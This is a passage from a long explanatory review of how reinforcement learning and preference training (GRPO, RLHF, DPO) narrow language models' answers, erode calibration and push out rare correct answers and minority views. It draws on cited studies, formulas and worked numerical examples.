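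He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability under the original model, then checked which had become more probable after training. Training usually raised the probability of common proofs but almost never that of the rarest, a pattern they call rank bias. The GRPO formula doesn't itself favour common proofs, so they suspect the bias comes from the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters.

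Rare correct answers matter most when a checker can find them among many attempts. If a model proves a theorem once in 512 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 512 attempts. Making the proof 20% more probable raises this to 70%, although the chance of success on a single attempt only rises from 0.20% to 0.23%.

The remedy is to give common correct proofs a smaller reward:

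reward for a correct proof = 1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G

G is the number of attempts, and the most probable attempt has rank 0. With 32 attempts, the reward for a correct proof ranges from 0.75 for the most probable to 0.99 for the least probable. A wrong proof always earns 0. He and colleagues also tried making two updates from each batch of attempts instead of one, which gives rare proofs more influence once the common ones have reached a built-in limit:

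| Training | Theorems proved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Bonus for unlikely proofs | 8,023 |
| Both | 8,065 |

The drawback was slightly lower accuracy with only one or two attempts. The last three versions also kept the model closer to its original state, but He and colleagues found that this change alone did not substantially help.

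This bonus is the reverse of a surprise penalty, because among correct proofs, the one with the lower q earns more. It is safe here because Lean has already verified the proof. If majority votes or a fallible judge decided which answers were correct, the same bonus could reward rare mistakes. Penalties for wrong answers also matter. *CoRPO* (2025) cites earlier work in which penalizing only wrong answers improved results at every number of attempts, while rewarding only correct ones reduced the variety of answers.

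Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the narrowing to the goal of training instead of the optimizer. Reinforcement learning normally maximizes the expected return, which is each outcome's reward multiplied by its probability and added up. In an idealised model, they show that the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes, i and j, changes as follows:

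rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is each outcome's current probability and a its advantage. (This p is not the chance of being right, and is closer to q.) If two answers are equally good, their advantages are equal, so the more common one grows faster.

Suppose a question has two equally good answers, which a model initially gives 10% and 2% of the time, and treat all other answers as a single wrong answer. When training has raised the combined share of the good answers to 93%, this formula puts the first at 91% and the second still at about 2%. Human preference data can also narrow a model's answers, but this effect would occur even if every rating were fair.

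Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often the outcome appears in the group. If 16 of 32 samples give one good answer and two give another, each of the 16 earns 2 and each of the two earns 16, so both answers receive the same total. They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known set of valid solutions, and measured what share of them the trained model could find:

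| Task | Ordinary GRPO | With rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Possible causal explanations | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit genetic data | 10% | 61% |

In a drug-design test limited to 10,000 evaluations, the method also found 1,580 different molecules above a strict quality threshold, while an established method found 418.

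The frequency estimates are noisy when groups are small or there are many possible outcomes. On the causal task, the share of solutions found varied between 18% and 44% depending on the group size and a cap that prevents extreme rewards. The method also suits questions with several valid answers better than questions with one. In theory, it trains a model to give each answer with a probability proportional to its reward. That is harmless if wrong answers get no reward, but a fallible judge might score the correct answer 0.9 and a plausible wrong one 0.6, and the model would then give the wrong answer 40% of the time.

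## Does training on human preferences push out unusual answers?

When a majority vote sets the reward, a correct minority answer loses because it is rare. In RLHF the reward comes from people, so a well-informed rater can reward a correct answer that the model seldom gives. But raters disagree, and they tend to like text that sounds familiar. Even if they only slightly prefer one kind of answer, training can make the model give it almost every time.

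### How a small majority becomes a large one

The reward model turns people's comparisons into scores. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between answer A's reward and answer B's is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 1.5, and A's reward is higher by about 0.41.

Developers then train the language model to maximise

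average reward − β × drift from the reference model.

The reference model is the language model before this stage of training. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability after training to its probability before, averaged over the answers the trained model gives. The penalty keeps the model from losing normal language as training raises its score. A smaller β weakens the penalty and lets the model move further from the reference model.

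The model that does best on this objective gives each answer its reference probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers, this means

trained odds = reference odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use this result to show how strongly RLHF favours the majority. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. If the reference model is indifferent between two answers and 60% of raters prefer the first, then at β = 0.1 the trained odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The 60:40 split has become 98:2. Other splits give the following shares for the majority's answer:

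| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The same formula holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Developers can stop earlier, which limits the effect but doesn't change the training objective.

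Whether the sharpening helps depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose raters make random mistakes and, on each question, 60% of them pick the correct answer. A model that copied them would be right 60% of the time, while the sharpened model would be right 98% of the time. But if 60% of raters believe a myth, the sharpened model repeats the myth 98% of the time. The formula gives the same odds in both cases because it contains only the raters' odds.

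Raters often make random mistakes. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is thought to be noise. The researchers therefore accept that some overweighting of the majority can be useful.

Concentrating on the most common kind of answer is less useful when a problem needs several attempts. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. In ten attempts, a model that kept the 60:40 split would have a more than 99% chance of trying coordinates at least once. With a split of about 98:2, the chance would be about 16%.

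### When the reference model decides

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, first consider training with no drift penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one answer, that answer gets a slightly higher reward, and a model that only maximises reward will always give it. They call this extreme outcome, in which the model disregards the minority's preference, "preference collapse".

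A penalty prevents that but introduces its own bias. Suppose someone asks for a drink suggestion, and the reference model recommends coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%. If raters are evenly split, their odds are 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so the trained model still recommends coffee 90% of the time, whatever β is. Xiao and colleagues stress that this happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They also show that measuring drift with a different formula from the same family doesn't remove the bias.

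Their alternative, preference matching, replaces the drift penalty with a bonus for variety equal to the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. The best model then gives each answer with probability proportional to e^reward, so if raters are evenly split between two answers, the model gives those answers equally often. When they fine-tuned two small models this way, with an adjustment to keep the text natural, the mismatch with the reward model was 29% and 41% smaller than with standard RLHF.

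Matching raters suits questions of taste, such as coffee or tea. On a factual question it would have the model repeat a myth 40% of the time if 40% of raters believed it. (The same mathematics also affects minority views on disputed questions, where matching people's opinions is a more plausible goal.)

### Raters prefer what sounds familiar

So far the raters' preferences have been about the answers themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also reward an answer for being typical. They draw on psychological findings that people like what they have met before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. They write the reward as

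reward = true usefulness + α × log(reference probability) + a constant for each question.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the reference probability, so a positive α lowers an answer's score in proportion to its surprisal. Typicality bias is therefore a penalty that raters put on surprise, probably without knowing it.

To test for it, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers were to the same question and had the same correctness rating. They measured how probable each answer was by its average log probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. If raters cared only about correctness, the more probable answers would not be rated more helpful.

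Typicality did have an effect, with α estimated at 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. In a larger set of 28,283 pairs, α was between 0.46 and 0.49 after adjusting for differences in correctness.

Answers matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. Clear, well-organised writing may be both more probable and more helpful, and if so, part of α reflects a real merit. In a second test, five base models gave a higher probability to the preferred answer in 52% to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets, but those pairs were not matched for correctness, so the preferred answers may have been better.

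If typicality bias does enter the reward, training compounds it. Substituting the biased reward into the formula for the best model gives

trained probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true usefulness/β).

When two answers are equally useful, the last factor cancels. Suppose the reference model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and α/β is 5. The exponent is then 6, so the odds become 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1, which is a 92:8 split. The raters' preference for familiar answers widened the reference model's 60:40 split, even though they saw no difference in usefulness.

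An α/β of 5 looks realistic, since an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 give 5.7. But the estimate of α used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. If the bias depends on the average, α must be divided by the number of tokens in the answer. With β at 0.1, a 60:40 split would then become 94:6 for one-token answers, 70:30 for five-token answers and 61:39 for 100-token answers. So the measured bias could have a large effect on a name or a date but very little on an essay.

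A correct answer can overcome typicality bias if raters recognise it. Suppose there are two one-token answers, a correct one with a reference probability of 2% and a familiar mistake with 20%. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, they become equally probable after training if 82% of raters would prefer the correct answer on its merits. Raters who can look the answer up will easily exceed that. Raters who can't will be closer to 50%, which leaves the familiar mistake far more probable. Typicality bias therefore works somewhat like a tie-breaker, and it does the most damage where people find the truth hard to check.

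### Confidence after training

Sharpening also makes a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose that, on each of 1,000 questions, a calibrated base model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The first answer is then correct on 600 questions and the second on 400. Sharpening the split to 92:8 doesn't change which answers are correct, so the model now has 92% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time.

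A user who asks each question once is slightly better off with the sharpened model. It is correct 58% of the time, compared with 52% for the base model, because it gives the likelier answer more often. But on the 400 questions where the less likely answer is correct, the sharpened model gives that answer in 8% of samples, down from 40% for the base model.

Nakkiran and colleagues cite earlier work, including OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, as evidence that base models' probabilities for the next token are typically calibrated. That covers multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer. In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they found that base models are also calibrated on the meaning of their answers until further training disrupts this.

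Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones, whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Models that were miscalibrated after further training were usually overconfident. Three versions of Mistral-7B help to isolate the cause. The base model and a version trained only to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version that then went through DPO was much worse.

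Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by what each kind of training optimizes for. A base model that is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time can predict its training text better by lowering its confidence, so training tends to remove the mismatch. Training towards a reward has no such correction, because a model that always gives the preferred answer gets more reward than one that gives it 60% of the time, even if 60% is the right level of confidence.

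Like preference training, written reasoning can upset calibration. Base models that reasoned in writing before answering mathematics questions were underconfident, since their most common answer was nearly always right but only slightly more common than the next. A developer who uses agreement among samples as a measure of p therefore has to recheck this measure after changing the training or the style of answer.

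Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean how well a model's probabilities separate valid continuations from invalid ones and how evenly they cover the valid ones. In the 14 models they studied, valid tokens often rank below invalid ones, so any cutoff either excludes valid tokens or admits invalid ones. Probability is also too concentrated on a few valid tokens, which leaves the other valid ones in a long tail mixed with invalid ones.

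In their simplest test, the researchers prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state. The model ranked all the valid answers above the invalid ones, but spread its probability very unevenly among the valid ones. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities, but it generally also makes invalid answers more likely, so it is hard to fix a model after training has concentrated its probability on a few answers.

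These losses multiply over a long answer. In an idealised model where almost every output must be valid, each point with a choice of continuations cuts the effective share of valid outputs by about half or more, so ten such points leave at most roughly one in 1,000. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open whether RLHF or another stage of training produces these losses. Larger models did only slightly better at ranking valid tokens first.

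### Losing wordings and losing facts

A model can become much less varied without losing any facts. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) had the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B continue the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times each. When mapped by meaning, the base model's continuations were widely scattered, while the chat model's fell into distinct clusters. When Mohammadi nudged the chat model away from its usual text, it returned to it. The chat model seems to have had a few set ways of describing the computer scientist. The study measured how similar the texts were but not how many of their claims were true, so it can't show whether the chat model dropped correct facts or only alternative phrasings.

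When a model always phrases an answer the same way, that matters to a novelist or an advertiser, but not to someone who wants to know who Grace Hopper was, as long as the answer is right. Losing variety is more serious when a question has many correct answers. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, asked 100 times to name a US state, answered California 95 times and named only one other state. Similarly, a doctor who repeatedly asks for possible causes of a symptom and gets the same two each time may miss the actual cause.

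Losing an unusual answer does the most harm when it is the only correct one and a familiar mistake replaces it. Low diversity alone doesn't show that this has happened, because a model that always gives the right date for a battle also has no diversity. To find such losses, researchers have to grade answers from before and after training and look for questions where the correct answer became rarer. Most studies of mode collapse measure only how varied the text is.

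### Is useful variety really falling?

Some of the variety in a base model's answers is worthless, so *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only differences in meaning among outputs that meet a standard of quality. On its open-ended tasks, models trained on preferences, particularly with reinforcement learning, often had less variety overall. But they had more variety among good outputs than base models or models trained only on example answers.

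Both results can be true. Suppose a base model produces 100 different outputs, of which 15 are good. A preference-trained model produces 90 good outputs out of 100, but only 30 of those are distinct. The second model has less variety but twice as many distinct good outputs, so it is the better choice for someone who can draw 100 samples.

But the second model's 30 good outputs may be the more conventional ones and may leave out several of the base model's 15. Its advantage can also reverse with more samples. In the theorem-proving experiments, the original model overtook the trained one once both had hundreds of attempts.

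Variety between answers can also become variety within each answer. Suppose a base model, asked why a bridge collapsed, blames corrosion in six short answers and overloading in four. A chat model that mentions both causes every time has no variety between its answers, yet each user learns more. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) examines this kind of shift, and when it labels answers to yes-or-no questions, it uses a separate category for those that present both sides. The bridge example would be a loss only if the longer answer left out a cause that some of the short ones mentioned, but a comparison that measures only how much answers differ would count it as a loss anyway.

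A third objection is that fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's answers less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. They divide the model's figure by the figure for the people it should resemble. If people split 60:40 between two answers, their figure is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the model splits 92:8, its figure is about 0.85, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied.

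The study compared programs written by four small chat models with human solutions to the same coding tasks, measuring variety by structural similarity rather than exact matches. Before fine-tuning, the ratio of model variety to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied less than humans and others more. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratios closer to 1 from both directions. Some of the excess variety may have come from programs that didn't work, because the models' programs only had to be readable as code, while the human ones had passed the tests.

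This result concerns supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples, so it doesn't contradict the formula for RLHF. A model that imitates people perfectly is as varied as they are, but perfectly maximising a reward produces the sharpened distribution however much preference data is collected. Skobelev and colleagues treat the effects of preference training as a separate distortion. They also describe earlier work in which RLHF made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference to variety in following instructions.

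Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model's output less varied. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared stories written by base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, labelling features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after tuning the larger models' stories were generally less varied. In the researchers' own training runs, fine-tuning on more examples reduced variety further.

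That seems to conflict with Skobelev and colleagues, who found that more examples brought variety to the right level. The results probably differ because the examples did. Skobelev and colleagues' models learned from many people's answers to the same question, while Springer and colleagues attribute the narrowing to instruction data that covers a limited range of content. In both cases the model moved towards the level of variety in its training data, and a larger model, which fits its data more closely, moved further. A developer who wants a model to keep rare correct answers therefore has to include some in the examples.

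### Getting the variety back

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no training. A user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The researchers reason that a sharpened model gives the most typical response to any request, so it repeats the same joke when asked for one but gives five different jokes when asked for a list. Asking for probabilities should make the list reflect the range the model learned from its original training text. In creative writing, this method raised a measure of diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with ordinary prompts.

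The tests on facts are more relevant here. One used 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as the request for a US state, and collected 100 responses to each. Another used 300 questions from SimpleQA, each with one correct answer, and collected five responses to each. The averages over the models tested were:

| Request | Correct answers covered | Responses that were correct | SimpleQA: top answer right | SimpleQA: any of five right |
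|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 10% | 100% | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| A list | 64% | 96% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| A list with probabilities | 67% | 96% | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| One answer after reasoning | 8% | 100% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| A list with probabilities after reasoning | 68% | 96% | 34.8% | 48.5% |

On questions with many correct answers, the gain is large but comes with about four wrong responses in 100. Most of the gain comes from asking for a list, and asking for probabilities as well adds only 3 points. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from adding probabilities. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked for all of them, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities improved a small Llama model's coverage by about 1 point.

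On SimpleQA, verbalized sampling raised the average share of questions with a correct answer among five from 43.0% to 44.8%. If mode collapse were preventing the models from stating many facts they knew, asking for five different answers should have produced a larger gain. Results varied widely by model, however. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the share rose from 25.6% to 38.3%, and a plain list did nearly as well. For Qwen3-235B, it fell from 60.3% to 49.8%. Even when one of the five answers is correct, someone still has to recognise it.

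Other repairs change the training. Slocum and colleagues split the drift penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to the reference and one that rewards variety. The weight on variety then replaces β in the exponent on the raters' odds. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and raters split 60:40 between them, a weight of 0.1 gives 98:2 as before, 0.2 gives 88:12, and 1 reproduces the raters' 60:40. In their experiments, the split penalty reduced overconfidence on factual multiple-choice questions and improved accuracy on hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. Text quality declined when the weight was too high, so an intermediate setting worked best.

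Springer and colleagues add short descriptions of topic and content to the original training text, so the model learns to choose a subject before it writes. Later training teaches it how to respond without changing how it chooses subjects. On stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a tuned 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model. The study measured variety and quality, but a wider range of story settings is not evidence that the model will state rare facts.

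*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to protecting unusual answers that are also correct. It trains a model on several different solutions to each problem and adds small random changes to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which the model learns to use as a cue for choosing among solutions. The mathematics problems came from a verified collection, and the method picked four solutions to each that differed as much as possible. With 64 attempts per problem, a model trained this way solved seven of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, compared with three after ordinary fine-tuning. On AIME 2025 both solved seven. Raters' preferences played no part in choosing the examples, so a correct but unfamiliar solution was as likely to be chosen as a familiar one, and more likely if it differed from the rest.

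## What happens to minority views?

Most of the questions so far had a right answer, so a rare answer was worth keeping only if it was correct. People also ask chatbots about policy, morals and unsettled science, where several answers can be defensible. On such questions, methods that favour the expected answer may leave out positions that few people hold.

### Three kinds of minority position

How much people today should pay to protect people in 2100 from climate change is largely a question of value. Someone who would pay far more or far less than most people has not made a factual mistake, and a fair answer would set out their reasons alongside the majority's.

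Scientists still dispute how much clouds will add to global warming. The question is factual, but the evidence doesn't settle it yet, so a minority estimate might have a 20% chance of being right. A fair answer would mention that estimate, the evidence for it and roughly how likely it is to be right.

The evidence has refuted the claim that human activity isn't warming the planet. The claim's p is close to 0, and a fair answer would say it is false and explain why, however many people believe it. *EcoEval*, a benchmark for answers about climate change, scores the correction of false beliefs separately from balance on climate policy.

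The unusual value, the open hypothesis and the refuted claim can all have the same low q, so a surprise penalty would suppress all three.

### Overton and distributional pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines several ways for a model to represent people who disagree. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

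Suppose 70% of a country wants a carbon tax, 20% prefers regulation and 10% wants neither. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot describes all three positions to every user. With a distributionally pluralistic chatbot that gives one position at a time, only one user in ten hears the case against both measures. Its answers as a whole match public opinion, which suits a researcher simulating a survey but leaves each user poorly informed. Like preference matching, such a chatbot would also repeat popular myths.

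Overton pluralism depends on what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. The second condition could admit a refuted claim because it is popular, and a small group's value judgment could fail both conditions. It would be better to judge factual claims by the evidence alone, and not to exclude a value judgment merely because few people hold it.

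*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that covering many viewpoints isn't enough unless the viewpoints are valid. Any list of acceptable views depends on who proposed and judged them, and an automated judge may be unreliable on unfamiliar perspectives.

A cautious, centrist answer doesn't solve the problem. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that more politically neutral models tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a moderate correlation).

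### Can models reproduce the spread of opinion?

Researchers can compare a model's answers with opinion polls. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an influential early study by Santurkar and colleagues that used 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to test how well nine models matched the opinions of different groups of Americans. Later work compared countries and found that models matched opinion best in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and worst in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh.

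Santurkar and colleagues observed in 2023 that base models came closer to the surveys. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested newer models and separated two tasks. In one, the model repeatedly answers as a single survey participant, and the researchers count the answers. In the other, it states what share of people it thinks would choose each option. They used 59 Pew questions about the economy, and asked about the public as a whole and about six groups, such as Republicans. The errors below are the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the real one:

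| Model | Answering as participants | Estimating the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, further trained | 45.8% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 24.8% | 27.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B, further trained | 37.2% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 27.4% | 22.3% |
| Olmo 3 32B, further trained | 42.7% | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 14.2% |

Assuming that all options were equally popular would give an error of 27.1%. All three further-trained models did much worse when they answered as participants, because their answers were too alike. Yet two of the three were better than their base versions at estimating the share of people who chose each option. A chatbot may therefore be able to report that 30% of people hold a view that the chatbot itself almost never expresses.

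Further training also made the simulated groups differ from each other about twice as much as the real groups did, which suggests that the models were reproducing stereotypes. The survey dates from 2019 and covers only economic opinion. The models that answered as participants had at most 32 billion parameters.

*POW* (2025) found that most of the language models it tested leaned left and liberal by default. Most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were both economically right-wing and liberal. The range of positions that Llama models argued for grew with successive versions, up to half of the political map that the study used.

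### Fewer claims than a web search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured how many different claims models make when they write freely instead of choosing from a poll's preset answers. The study, led by the University of Copenhagen, tested 27 models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, with 200 differently worded requests per topic.

Llama 3.1 70B split the responses into about 70 million individual claims. An entailment model then grouped the claims that had the same meaning. To measure the variety of these groups, the researchers used a formula with which ecologists measure the variety of species:

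diversity = e^H

Here H is calculated like semantic entropy, but from groups of claims and with natural logarithms. Four equally common claims have a diversity of 4. If one claim makes up 85% and the other three 5% each, the diversity drops to about 1.8, because a reader would rarely see the other three.

A varied source needs more sampling before its rare claims turn up. The researchers therefore used the number of claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate how much of each source's range they had seen. They then reduced the larger samples to make the comparison fair.

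They compared the models with the top 40 Google results for each topic, and every model scored lower. GPT-5, the best of them, averaged 2,621, about 16% lower than the web pages' 3,110. The university's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), wrongly gives this difference as 18.7%, which is how much higher the web pages scored than GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete.

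The gap has been shrinking. In every family except Qwen, newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Access to search results also raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more, as Wright and colleagues suggest.

However, the formula counts false claims as well as true ones, so a small model that makes things up would score well, as would a set of web pages that includes conspiracy theories. This could partly explain why small models and web search score higher, and Wright and colleagues say that diversity should be considered together with factuality. The scores also combine 200 responses or 40 web pages, so they describe what the public as a whole might see, which is far more than one person sees by opening only the first search result.

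Another of their tests is less open to this objection because it counted only claims that matched a Wikipedia article. For five of eight countries, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than Wikipedia in the local language, and they did not reflect the local version significantly more for any country. Someone who asks in English about a foreign historical event is therefore more likely to get English speakers' account of it.

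### Do different models give the same answers?

A user who wants another view can ask a second chatbot, but this helps only if it answers differently. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, with 50 responses per model to each request. A program rated how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

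In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined what these similarity scores mean. Two responses to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Pairs that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Some of the repetition is therefore real, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

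Of 750 responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models, 80.5% described time as a river. But the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study measured how often people would choose it. Asking for imagery that avoids clichés reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses the researchers could classify, but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas.

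These results concern metaphors and mottos rather than opinions, so they give little direct evidence about minority views. In a more relevant test, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each response and found that reward models matched the average rating less well where people disagreed. A developer who trains on reward model scores may therefore favour one answer where people simply have different tastes.

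### A preference for existing policies

Chatbots may also favour whatever is already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, published in *Environmental Research Communications*. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of the study's dilemmas, in which pausing wind turbines during bird migration would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. One chatbot advised against the pause when it was a new proposal but advised keeping it when it was an existing policy.

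The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 requests for each of six chatbots. On average, the chatbots backed existing plans about 70% of the time and new ones about 34%. So the framing alone must have changed the advice in at least 36% of the pairs. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot answered.

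The study also found that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times as high for existing plans. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, describes this as "7.5 times more likely", but 70% is only about twice 34%.

This bias works against anyone who proposes a change, and such people are often in the minority at first. It doesn't consistently favour one political side. In the wind turbine example, it protects either the birds or the emissions savings, depending on which policy came first.

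Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because change has drawbacks and people can examine an existing policy's record. Wynes told the University of Waterloo, in *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), that favouring the status quo might be very good for proven medical advice, though not for climate. The experiment shows that framing matters a great deal, but not how much it should matter. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of a preference for the status quo.

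People have a similar bias. In an experiment reported in *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), participants rated a town layout lower when it was planned than when it was already in place. Models may exaggerate such biases. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did.

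### Could narrow answers make knowledge narrower?

Some researchers fear a feedback loop in which chatbots give a narrow range of answers, people who rely on them write a narrower range of text, and the next models learn from that text. Andrew Peterson calls the result knowledge collapse and, as quoted by Wright and colleagues, describes people getting their knowledge through "a partial and increasingly narrow subset of views".

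Wright and colleagues measured the first step, the narrower range of answers. Some experimental evidence suggests that people then adopt a model's views. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on a study in which people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with AI suggestions. The researchers concluded that these suggestions can influence what the writers think, but that doesn't show that the opinions of a whole population are converging.

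The evidence for the last step comes mainly from artificial training setups. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models collapse when they are trained repeatedly on text generated by earlier models. Real training data also includes text by people and many different models, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that a variety of models reduces the danger.

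How much a minority claim declines depends on whether people have other sources for it. Suppose 10% of the texts on a topic mention the claim. Models write half of all new texts, and they mention the claim 80% as often as the texts they learned from. If people have other sources and keep mentioning the claim in 10% of their own texts, its overall share settles at about 8.3%. If people mention it only as often as they come across it, the share shrinks by a tenth with each generation of models, reaching about 3.5% after ten generations and continuing to fall.

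A minority claim can survive even if models underreport it, provided that enough people learn about it elsewhere. We don't yet know whether they will. Wright and colleagues found an increase in diversity, which is evidence against a collapse so far, although improvements in the models could be hiding a loss of variety in the text they learn from. They also warn that consulting the web may stop helping if models come to write most of it.

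### The risk of false balance

A chatbot that reports more minority claims could make weak ones look respectable. Journalists create the same problem, known as false balance, when they give a refuted claim as much space as the evidence against it. Earth Hero's *Are AI Chatbots Biased on Climate?* describes a mild case in which the chatbot Grok first attributed climate change to "both natural and human-induced factors", then acknowledged that human activity largely accounts for the current rate of change.

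Sorensen and colleagues accept that a badly drawn Overton window can have this effect. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, although they noted in 2024 that models struggled to do so. Grief-Albert and colleagues' results suggest that newer models can estimate public support fairly well. But public support is the wrong measure for a factual claim. If a third of people believe a claim that nearly every study contradicts, a chatbot that reported only the level of public support would mislead its users.

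False balance is therefore a good reason to report how strong the evidence is, but not to leave out every unpopular position. The concern doesn't apply in the same way to questions of value, since evidence can't refute a minority's priorities. In a live factual dispute, leaving out the minority position is the opposite error, because it makes the majority view look more certain than it is.

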